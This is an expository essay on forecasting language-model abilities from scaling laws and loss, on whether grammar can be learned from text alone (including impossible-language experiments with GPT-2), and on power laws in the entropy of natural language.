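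All-or-nothing marking doesn't seem to explain every jump. The 2025 survey lists tasks on which performance jumped even when models could earn partial credit, including arithmetic with remainders, questions about chemical elements and translation between French and English. All-or-nothing marking is also sometimes appropriate, because a program with one wrong token out of 20 will often fail to run.

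### Thresholds in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) criticizes the new way of marking, the Brier score. To calculate it, one subtracts 1 from the probability the model gave the correct option, squares the result, and adds the squares of the probabilities it gave the other options. Lower scores are better. Suppose a question has four options, and the correct one is equally likely to be in any position. One model always puts all its probability on option A, and another gives every option 25%.

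Always certain of A: (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 2) = 1.5

Always 25% each: 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The second score is twice as good, even though neither model uses any information from the question. A Brier score can therefore improve smoothly as a model becomes less confident, before it learns anything about the task.

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They reported that some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to a certain point and then improved, and that this turning point remained under smoother metrics. Their definition also avoids relying on size, which is a poor guide to ability on its own, since Chinchilla is better than Gopher at almost everything despite being a quarter of its size.

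A third view is that larger models have no new ability except to make better use of the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument in 2021. This view may well be right about particular tasks, but small models did in-context learning badly and GPT-3 did it well, so that improvement is still a surprise.

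None of these positions would have helped a forecaster much at the time. Suppose that the largest existing model gets 85% of tokens right, and the next might plausibly get 90% or 95%. A forecast of token accuracy would be off by at most five points. But if an answer has 20 tokens and all must be correct, the model would score 12% at the lower accuracy and 36% at the higher. The forecaster would also have to know in advance to plot token accuracy, and Schaeffer's team found its smooth curves by going back to results that had already surprised people. Similarly, a scaling law can show how large a model must be to reach a given loss, but nobody knows the loss below which an ability appears until someone has trained a model past that threshold.

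### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick one of a few options. A year after the mirage argument, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

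A model begins with a probability for the correct answer among everything it might write next. The testing program then discards whatever isn't on the list of options and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. Finally, it counts the question as right if the correct option has the largest share. An invented example shows how a better model can lose a mark:

| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
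|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, but tempting | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is lower. But it has also learned that people write answers like the tempting one, so it now gives that answer even more probability and gets the question wrong.

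Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each scoring step weakens the relationship between computation and performance. On one set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose closely in step with computation for about 90% of questions. After the program discarded everything except the listed options, this was true of only 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score, which is a smoother measure, did not restore it. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes. The team thought this might be possible, but they had only explained the difficulty and had not yet produced a forecast.

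### Predicting a score before training the model

Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. Krajewski and colleagues fit accuracy directly to the amount of computation, while Snell and colleagues (2024) are among those who relate accuracy to pretraining loss. Ruan and colleagues (2024) use the published scores of many models to estimate a more general level of capability. Results have been mixed. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Combining tasks can help. Schaeffer's 2024 paper cites work by Gadre and colleagues in which dozens of benchmarks together gave a clearer trend than any one of them.

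A newer method tackles the case that defeated OpenAI's forecast, where small models score close to zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by giving the model part of the solution. They might show it the first half of the working, for example, or the whole of it with half the words hidden. A model too weak to solve the problem alone can then finish it some of the time, and its score rises smoothly as it gets more help. In its simplest form, their formula is:

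accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and the researchers estimate the three β values from small models. Help and computation both go into the same sum, so extra help for a small model has the same effect as extra training. To forecast how a large model will do alone, they put in its computation and set H to zero. (The full version also lets accuracy stay flat near zero for a while, and level off below 100%.)

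They tried this on a series of models that differed mainly in scale, using GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The smaller models, with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, got almost nothing right unaided. Their results with hints were enough to predict the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models missed by 13 points, and including models with a tenth of the largest one's computation only reduced the error to 12. Across several families of models and three tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, using hints reduced the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

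This large improvement weakens the claim that nobody can predict an ability while small models show no sign of it. But the large models already existed when the researchers made these forecasts, so they were testing whether the method would have worked. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so someone must have thought of the ability first.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of looking for the right formula. It learned from 144 training runs how scores on 66 tasks develop over time. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped formulas had an error of 3.56, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, which the network did not have. On models from an unfamiliar family, the formulas'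 errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

These low errors are less impressive than they look, because many of the scores hardly changed. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network and 3.6 for the formula. The experiment gives better evidence that loss leaves out useful information, since the network predicted scores more accurately when it could see the probability of each token in a sample of text than when it had only the average.

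Researchers can also measure predictions on more relevant tokens. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, recorded how strongly models predicted each next step in expert solutions to hard problems. A model that can't solve a problem may still rate a correct step as likely when given one. The team used these records to rank 18 models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The correlation with the actual ranking was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the same models by their loss on ordinary web text gave only 0.36. However, a ranking doesn't show what score each model will get, and the method still had to learn from some models' results on similar tests.

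The successful forecasters knew which test mattered and had models that already got some of it right, or could with enough help. The new model also resembled the old ones. Forecasts get worse the further they reach beyond existing models, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors in a fitted curve add up when researchers extend it far. This helps explain why Steinhardt's own MATH forecast for 2023 came close, since he was looking only one year ahead and Minerva had already shown what a model could do on that test.

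### What the pretraining formula leaves out

The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The performance users see also depends on what developers do after pretraining, how long the model works on an answer, and which text it learned from.

Post-training matters much more for some tasks than for others. *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026. On a test of broad knowledge, models without post-training came close to the best post-trained models that used the same computation, but they were far behind in mathematics and following instructions. Even if people in 2020 had known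 the loss of every future model, they would have underestimated these two abilities unless they had also foreseen post-training.

Developers can also let a trained model do more work on each question. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a shift from learning during training towards learning when someone uses the model. The extra work can greatly change a model's score without changing its loss. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a computer can check each solution. If the model makes 10 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The number of parameters and training tokens stays the same, so the Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss whether the model scores 30% or 97%.

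The formula includes the number of training tokens but not their content, although its constants can differ between datasets. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study finding that better data shifts the ideal balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. Data can also favour a particular task. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 scored 92% on the test, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was a stronger model in many ways, so it's unclear how much those problems helped, but they would have made almost no difference to a loss averaged over all text.

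Data may also explain a disagreement about whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. In 2023 Liu and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in what they can do. In 2025 Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues, who rely on the second result, add that the models must have learned from the same data. Loss may therefore be a good guide to ability within one company's series of models, but it's a much worse one for comparing models from different companies, which is what Patel and colleagues were doing when they found a correlation of only 0.36.

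### A steady index and a sudden jump

Recent progress can look smooth by one measure and abrupt by another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

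ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% around the time it released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Progress on the index looked ordinary over the same six months.

Average performance can improve smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly. If 50 tests each went from 0% to 100% in a single month, with a different test making the jump each month, the average would rise by exactly 2 points a month for about four years. A forecaster could predict that average perfectly without knowing which test would jump next.

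The jump on ARC-AGI-3 isn't a clean example of an emergent ability in Wei's sense, though. The models came from different companies and differed in their data and post-training as well as their scale. The harness, which is the code that controls what a model sees and how it acts, also made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long task, a 37-point gain that didn't come from training.

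A scaling law relates performance to something a developer can choose, such as model size. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index is a trend over calendar time, not a scaling law, and it combines the effects of scale with those of better methods, bigger budgets and the attention that a well-known test attracts. Zhang and colleagues separated some of these effects by comparing older and newer models that had used the same amount of computation in pretraining. On four of their six tests, the best scores for a given amount of computation stayed about the same from one period to the next. In mathematics they kept rising, so some of the progress there came from something other than scale.

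The two kinds of trend can also end for different reasons. If every company stopped training larger models, the index would probably slow or level off, and anyone who had extrapolated from it would be wrong. The scaling law would be unaffected, because it only describes what would happen if somebody trained a larger one.

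## Whether grammar can be learned from text alone

Scaling laws describe how much a model improves with more text, but they rest on the assumption that it can learn what it needs from text. Many linguists doubted this for grammar. Since the 1960s Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of his time, has argued that the sentences children hear contain too little information to determine the grammar they learn, so children must be born with part of it. Anyone who thought the same applied to machines would not have expected a program to learn correct English from text alone.

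### Which "will" to move

Hunter (2024) reviews the usual example, the English yes-no question, in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front: "Will the dog bark?" A child who hears many such pairs might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will" or "can"). That rule fails for "The dog that will chase the cat will bark." Moving the first "will" gives "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?", which is not English. The correct question is "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?"

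A rule that always moves the last auxiliary fails too, because turning "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark" into a question requires moving the first one. The real rule depends on how words group into phrases. "The dog that will chase the cat" is one phrase, the subject of the sentence, and speakers ignore any auxiliary inside it.

Linguists call Chomsky's argument the poverty of the stimulus. In outline, following Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, it runs:

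1. The sentences a child hears fit many possible rules, including wrong ones such as "move the first auxiliary".
2. Adults don't reliably correct the child or explain the rule.
3. Children settle on the right rule anyway. In an experiment from 1987, those older than about four and a half consistently applied it.
4. A learner with no knowledge of language would have no reason to prefer this rule to the others.
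5. Children must therefore be born with biases that are specific to language.

The first step depends on how often children hear a sentence that rules out the wrong answer. By one estimate, such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. But a child who hears 10 million words, in sentences averaging five words, hears 2 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000.

Children may also learn from indirect evidence. If they hear "The dog that will chase the cat is hungry" and then "It is hungry", they can work out that "the dog that will chase the cat" behaves as a unit, without hearing a question. This also weakens the fourth step, since a general learner that has discovered phrases for other reasons might well use them in its rule for questions.

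### Two theorems about ideal learners

People on both sides have appealed to mathematics. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that receives grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. Every sentence of the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct. Gold proved that if a collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in the collection.

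To see why, suppose one language contains only the sentence "very good". The next also contains "very very good", the third adds "very very very good", and so on. One more language allows any number of "very"s. A hostile teacher can repeat "very good" until the learner guesses the first language, as it eventually must if it can learn that language. The teacher then adds "very very good", waits for the learner to guess the second language, and continues this way forever. The learner eventually hears every sentence of the infinite language but never stops changing its guess.

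The proof needs strong assumptions. The teacher may present sentences in any order, including one chosen to mislead, and never says that a sentence is wrong. The learner must be able to identify every language in the collection exactly. Some readers took the theorem as support for innate grammar, because a child who considers fewer languages can avoid the problem. But the theorem doesn't show that this restriction must be specific to language.

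Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi reached a positive result in *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007) by changing these assumptions. They supposed that a random process, one a computer could simulate, produces the text. Their learner considers every program that might be producing it and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program for the true process is K bits long, the learner gives any text at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process does. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the loss:

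learner's total loss − total loss of a perfect predictor ≤ K bits

The limit covers the whole text, however long. If describing English took 10 million bits (an invented figure), the learner's average extra loss would be at most 0.1 bits per word over 100 million words and at most 0.00001 bits per word over a trillion.

This learner can also discover that a sentence is ungrammatical without being told. A grammar that allows "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" assigns some probability to questions of that kind. If they never appear, that grammar predicts the text slightly worse than one that forbids them, and the learner gradually stops relying on it.

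Neither theorem settles what a transformer can do. A transformer never has to identify English exactly, and developers don't arrange its training text to mislead it, so Gold's result doesn't rule out its becoming very good at English. Chater and Vitányi's learner cannot be built, because no computer can weigh every possible program. It would also learn to predict the output of a cipher with a 256-bit key with a total prediction loss of little more than 256 bits, which no practical learner can do. Their theorem therefore shows that text contains enough information to learn from, but not that a network could extract it.

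### The argument over ChatGPT

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that language models had shown in practice that grammar can be learned from text. They write grammatical sentences, including ones unlike any in their training data, though nobody programmed a grammar into them. He concluded that linguists had been wrong to think grammatical knowledge required innate principles, and that the models deserved to be taken seriously as theories of language.

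That same year, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull took the opposite view in a New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They claimed that such programs "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is one that people could not acquire naturally as children. Linguists often give examples with rules that count words, such as forming a question by moving the third word of the sentence. If a system would learn such a language as easily as English, its success with English can't explain why people never speak impossible languages.

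These arguments are less directly opposed than they sound. Piantadosi mainly asked whether a learner without a built-in grammar can acquire one, while Chomsky and his co-authors wanted to explain why human languages are the way they are. A learner could acquire a grammar without helping to explain why languages take the form they do.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald tried to find a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). Their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), argues that models do not replace linguistic theories, which still give the best description of what speakers know. But they think the models' success changes ideas about what innate biases might look like. A hard bias rules out a grammar altogether, while a soft one only makes the learner need more evidence before adopting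 it and may help with many tasks besides language. In their view, language models show that soft, general biases can be enough to learn the core of a language.

Two commentators, Rawski and Heinz, called Futrell and Mahowald's centrism "an illusion". Futrell and Mahowald do concede less to Chomsky's tradition than to its rivals. They write that researchers who believed in learning from the distribution of words, as Harris and Firth did, could say they had known this approach would work, but that Chomsky's followers could not.

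Researchers can test Chomsky's claim about impossible languages. The same tests can help check Wolfram's suggestion that language is simpler than it seems.

### Training models on impossible English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test. They took the BabyLM dataset, about 100 million words of English chosen to resemble what a child might hear and read, and made several versions of it by altering every sentence according to a different rule for each version. They then trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version and tested each model on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way. The table shows the main versions, with examples simplified so that each word is one token.

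| Version | What happens to each sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| English | Nothing | The dog will chase the cat |
| Random shuffle | The words go into a new random order every time | will cat The the dog chase |
| Fixed shuffle | All sentences of the same length get the same scrambled order | chase The cat will the dog |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other word comes first, then the rest | The will the dog chase cat |
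| Full reversal | The words run backwards | cat the chase will dog The |
| Partial reversal | The words after a random marker run backwards | The dog [R] cat the chase will |
| Counting rule | A marker for singular or plural comes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf [S] |

The researchers compared perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English had the lowest perplexity in its group throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. Shuffling words only within small blocks raised perplexity less, and the smaller the blocks, the smaller the increase. The reversed languages were close to their English control, and the differences were very small for the counting rules.

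The model's difficulty with the random shuffle is not evidence about its biases, because even a perfect predictor would do worse on shuffled sentences than on unshuffled ones. Ten different words can appear in 3.6 million orders, so choosing one at random can add up to 21.8 bits of uncertainty to a ten-word sentence.

The fixed shuffle is much more informative because it is reversible. Anyone who knows the rule can turn each scrambled sentence back into the original English sentence, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss on both languages. GPT-2 still learned the scrambled language less well, so the difference must come from the learner. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns more easily from languages with information locality, where words that help predict each other tend to be close together. English has this property, and scrambling destroys much of it.

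The researchers then looked more closely at the counting rules, which linguists find most interesting. The models predicted the marker best when it came right after the verb, as an English ending does, but they could also learn to expect it four words later. When the researchers copied a model's internal state from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, the model often switched to the plural marker. The models for all three versions carried information about the subject's number similarly, but the one with the natural rule learned to do so sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

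### Counting words or crossing a distance

Hunter objects that this comparison misses Chomsky's point. The marker is next to the verb in the natural version but four words away in the counting version. The versions therefore differ in distance as well as in whether the learner has to count, and a model might do worse on the counting version just because distant connections are harder.

Linguists have never denied that human languages connect distant words. In the question about the dog, "will" ends up far from its usual place. But they observe that such connections depend on phrases, never on a fixed number of words. Hunter therefore proposes putting the marker at the end of the verb's object. In "He clean the bookshelf with glee", the marker would come after "bookshelf" under this rule and after "glee" under the counting rule. Both rules separate the marker from the verb, but Hunter's doesn't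 require counting words.

Building such a language is difficult because linguists disagree about where some phrases end, and software would have to find the boundaries in millions of sentences. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) welcomed the proposal as a new pair of languages to test. The original experiment shows that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when related words are close together. Until someone tests the new pair, it won't be clear whether GPT-2 also learns rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting.

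Evelina Leivada and her colleagues argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that linguists have no solid theory of which languages are impossible, and that ranking languages from less to more impossible is therefore arbitrary.

The evidence from people is also limited, since nobody could ethically raise a child on scrambled English. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes one of the earliest tests, in which researchers taught a man with an exceptional gift for languages both Berber and Epun, an invented language with unnatural rules. Other researchers taught adults real and impossible versions of Italian. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the adults learned the impossible version about as accurately and quickly as the real one, although brain scans suggested that they processed it differently.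 If people can learn such rules as a puzzle, then learning them does not show that a model is unlike people.

### When the preference disappears

Later experiments have had conflicting results. Kallini and Potts list two studies from 2025, one led by Tianyang Xu and the other by Xiulin Yang, that covered more languages and broadly agreed with the original. But Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found almost no preference for natural languages.

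Researchers trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The natural language was easier to learn on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Results depended heavily on the alteration. When the researchers swapped neighbouring words, the natural version was easier in eight of the nine languages. When they reversed whole sentences, or swapped only the first and third words, it was easier in just two.

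Counting wins in this way treats a tiny difference like a large one, and Ziv and colleagues report that most pairs of learning curves nearly coincided. Swapping the first and third words leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a large effect. Ziv's team also split text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used a different training schedule. They admit that such choices could reverse the results. Still, if a preference for natural language depends on the training schedule, it's too fragile to explain why whole classes of language don't exist.

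In their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell conclude that models learn many impossible languages about as well as real ones, and that those that are harder to learn are just more complex or random. That explanation is clearly right for the random shuffle. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version in the 2024 experiment was harder to learn than English, though some only slightly.

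A small follow-up, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), found a much larger gap. GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on natural English, 1.63 on a version with an unnatural rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed English. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which reversal made little difference. The training runs lasted fewer than 200 recorded steps, whereas Kallini's team saw clear differences only after about 500, so the result may mostly reflect how the models behave early in training.

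Changes in word order seem to affect larger models less. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models ranging from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching version of English.

| Version | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
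|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar, and that large models' results are closer to Chomsky's prediction than small models' results are. But the large models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the altered language differed from languages they knew. Similarly, if a child learns Pig Latin after English, that does not show that Pig Latin is as easy to acquire as a first language.

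Size also explains less of the change than the table suggests. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had a gap of 36.6% on the fixed shuffle, while a Qwen model of the same size had a gap of 22.4%. Among the Qwen models, the gap stayed at about 22% from half a billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the 14-billion-parameter version. Differences in training data or in how the models divide text into tokens may explain much of the rest.

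### What 100 million words can teach

A model that learns grammar from trillions of words doesn't refute an argument about children, who hear far fewer. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. According to Jia's team, Llama 3.2 was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as much text as a 100-million-word dataset.

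The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words. Its organisers reported that the best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, and that teams did better when they used more computation, even though the amount of text was fixed. Models in the competition have learned a good deal of grammar, but a general grammar score averages results on easy patterns with results on the rare ones in Chomsky's argument.

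Yang and colleagues tested whether models could learn the rules for rare constructions. They assembled training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words from conversations with children, subtitles, stories and other sources. They searched the three smaller sets for sentences that directly demonstrated these rules and removed all they found, so that the models would have to rely on indirect evidence. Then they gave the models pairs of sentences and checked whether the models assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

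Besides yes-no questions, the test covered three rules that linguists often cite. "Islands" are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong. "Binding" determines whom a word like "himself" can refer to, so "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong. The third rule allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Guessing would score 50%.

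| Training text | Yes-no questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| 30 million words | 54.7% | 72.0% | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| 50 million words | 53.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
| 100 million words (nothing removed) | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-2's original 40 gigabytes | 78.7% | 95.1% | 77.5% | 43.6% |

The models learned something about islands and binding from amounts of text that a child might plausibly hear. On yes-no questions, the classic case, they did barely better than guessing, and more text didn't help until there was vastly more of it. GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90% on every part of the test. (The original GPT-2 probably failed on "wanna" because written text rarely contains the word.)

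Even scores somewhat above 50% don't prove that a model has learned a rule about phrases. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 60.7% on the yes-no questions after training on 10 million words, better than the transformer. The counting model can't represent the structure of a long sentence, so it must have got some pairs right because their wording happened to favor the correct answer.

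Putting the direct examples back into the training text made no consistent difference. With them, the transformers scored 55.0%, 53.3% and 54.1% on yes-no questions at the three smaller sizes, almost the same as without them. This counts against the idea that the models failed only because the crucial sentences are rare. The researchers also tried giving models a helpful bias by training them first on nested brackets, guiding their attention with sentence diagrams, or making them focus on recent words early in training. These changes improved the models' overall grammar but did not consistently help with the four rules.

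Children learn most of these rules from fewer words than language models do, though researchers test the two differently. Children also hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. Their advantage could come from this extra information, from a better general way of learning, or from an innate grammar, as Chomsky thinks.

### Languages shaped by memory

If natural languages are easier for some learners than scrambled ones, the reason may be how languages evolved. People hear and produce language one piece at a time and can hold only a limited amount in mind. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025), Richard Futrell and Michael Hahn suggest that, over generations, these limits favour languages in which predicting what comes next requires little memory of what came before.

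The order of a message can affect how much a listener must remember to predict the rest. Suppose a message reports two coin tosses and gives each result twice. It could put the repeats together, as in heads, heads, tails, tails, or alternate them, as in heads, tails, heads, tails. Both orders convey the same two bits. The listener never has to remember more than one result at a time when the repeats are together, but has to remember both after the second word when they alternate. Averaged over the four positions, the first order needs half a bit of memory and the second needs one bit.

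Futrell and Hahn measure this burden with a quantity called predictive information, which builds on Shannon's conditional entropy:

E = Σ (F_N − F_∞), added up over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on

As before, F_N is the conditional entropy of a symbol given the previous N − 1 symbols, and F_∞ is its value with unlimited context. If the last few symbols are nearly as useful for prediction as the whole context, F_N approaches F_∞ quickly and E is small. In their simulations, codes with low E divided a message into fairly independent parts and kept each part together, much as languages do with words and phrases. They also found that real languages have lower E than artificially rearranged versions, in their sounds, word forms and word order.

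This would make it less of a coincidence that a text predictor can learn a language. Human memory would have pushed languages towards mostly local patterns, which are also easier for a network to learn, even if it doesn't have a human memory. Kallini and Potts point out that many models have near-perfect memory over long stretches of text, and suggest that limiting it might make models' preferences more human. *Language Re-generation* (2026), a study of whether models can restore scrambled sentences, also treats locality as the best-documented constraint on what people can learn.

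The theory also explains why reversal does so little harm in most of the experiments. Earlier words carry as much information about later words as later words do about earlier ones, so reversing a text leaves E unchanged. A fixed shuffle raises E because it separates words that belong together. But since reversal doesn't change E, limited memory, measured this way, cannot explain why no community speaks English backwards.

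Locality can't fully explain the models' success either, because the counting models of 2007 were well suited to using local patterns and still could not write a coherent page.

### What follows for the surprise

People who say that language has turned out to be learnable may mean that a learner without a built-in grammar can acquire one from text, given enough of it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that language models have "decisively demonstrated" this, and for written English that is hard to dispute. But this doesn't show that a learner could do it with as little text as a child gets, and no model in Yang's experiment managed that for yes-no questions. It also doesn't show that English is easier to learn than other possible languages. Small models do learn English more easily than versions that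 scatter related words, but they show weak or no preference for it over reversed or slightly rearranged versions.

A linguist could therefore have accepted Chomsky's argument about children in 2018 and still predicted that GPT-3 would write grammatical English, because the argument doesn't apply to a learner given hundreds of billions of words. Researchers who assumed that a machine would need a built-in grammar however much it read were wrong about learning from large amounts of data. Wolfram's explanation holds only if natural language is unusually easy to learn, and the experiments support this mainly for one property, the tendency of related words to stay close together.

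## Whether scaling laws come from the structure of language

As a language model is trained on more text, its loss falls along a smooth curve, and the curve's steepness determines how much text the next improvement will take. Cagnetta and colleagues claim to have predicted this steepness from two statistics of the text. If they are right, scaling laws partly reflect the structure of language. But researchers at Meta trained models on random sequences with almost no structure and got curves of the same shape.

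These curves follow power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed number always multiplies the other by a fixed number too. For example, a model's excess loss, the part above the lowest loss any predictor could reach, might halve whenever the training text grows tenfold. It would then halve between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and also between 1 billion and 10 billion. The exponent, which measures how steeply the excess loss falls, would be about 0.30, because 10^(−0.30) is about one half.

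### Hilberg's straight line

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's graph of conditional entropy with logarithmic scales on both axes, which turn a power law into a straight line. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), about a dozen points lay roughly on such a line. He conjectured that the total entropy of a passage grows as the square root of its length:

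H(n characters) ∝ n^0.5

If this holds for texts of any length, a passage four times as long contains only twice as much information. The uncertainty about the next character falls as n^(−0.5) and approaches zero, so a perfect predictor with enough context would hardly ever be wrong. Shannon thought the same data showed the uncertainty levelling off by about 100 letters of context.

A weaker version, which *L²M* (2025) calls the relaxed Hilberg conjecture, allows every token to add some unpredictable information and applies the power law only to the rest. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, points out that Hilberg's exponent of 0.5 was based on very short contexts. Later estimates, made by compressing much larger collections of text, put it at about 0.8 and found little difference between languages. With this exponent, the uncertainty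 about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−0.2), where n is the context length. Halving the excess above that floor takes 32 times as much context, compared with 4 times under Hilberg's exponent.

Researchers can now use language models to test this over much longer distances. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that uncertainty kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters, and that models learned to use the more distant text only gradually during training. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, studied historical books and scientific documents of about 131,000 tokens. Using four published models, they measured how much uncertainty fell with each doubling of the context, so they didn't need to know the floor, and found that it fell every time.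 The exponents ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, so halving the uncertainty above the floor takes roughly 6 to 13 times as much context.

The models stand in for a perfect predictor, so these figures depend on how well they use a long context. But models of different sizes and from different companies gave similar results. The earlier text became less useful when the researchers shuffled blocks of 24 tokens in it, so some of the benefit came from its order and not just from which words had appeared.

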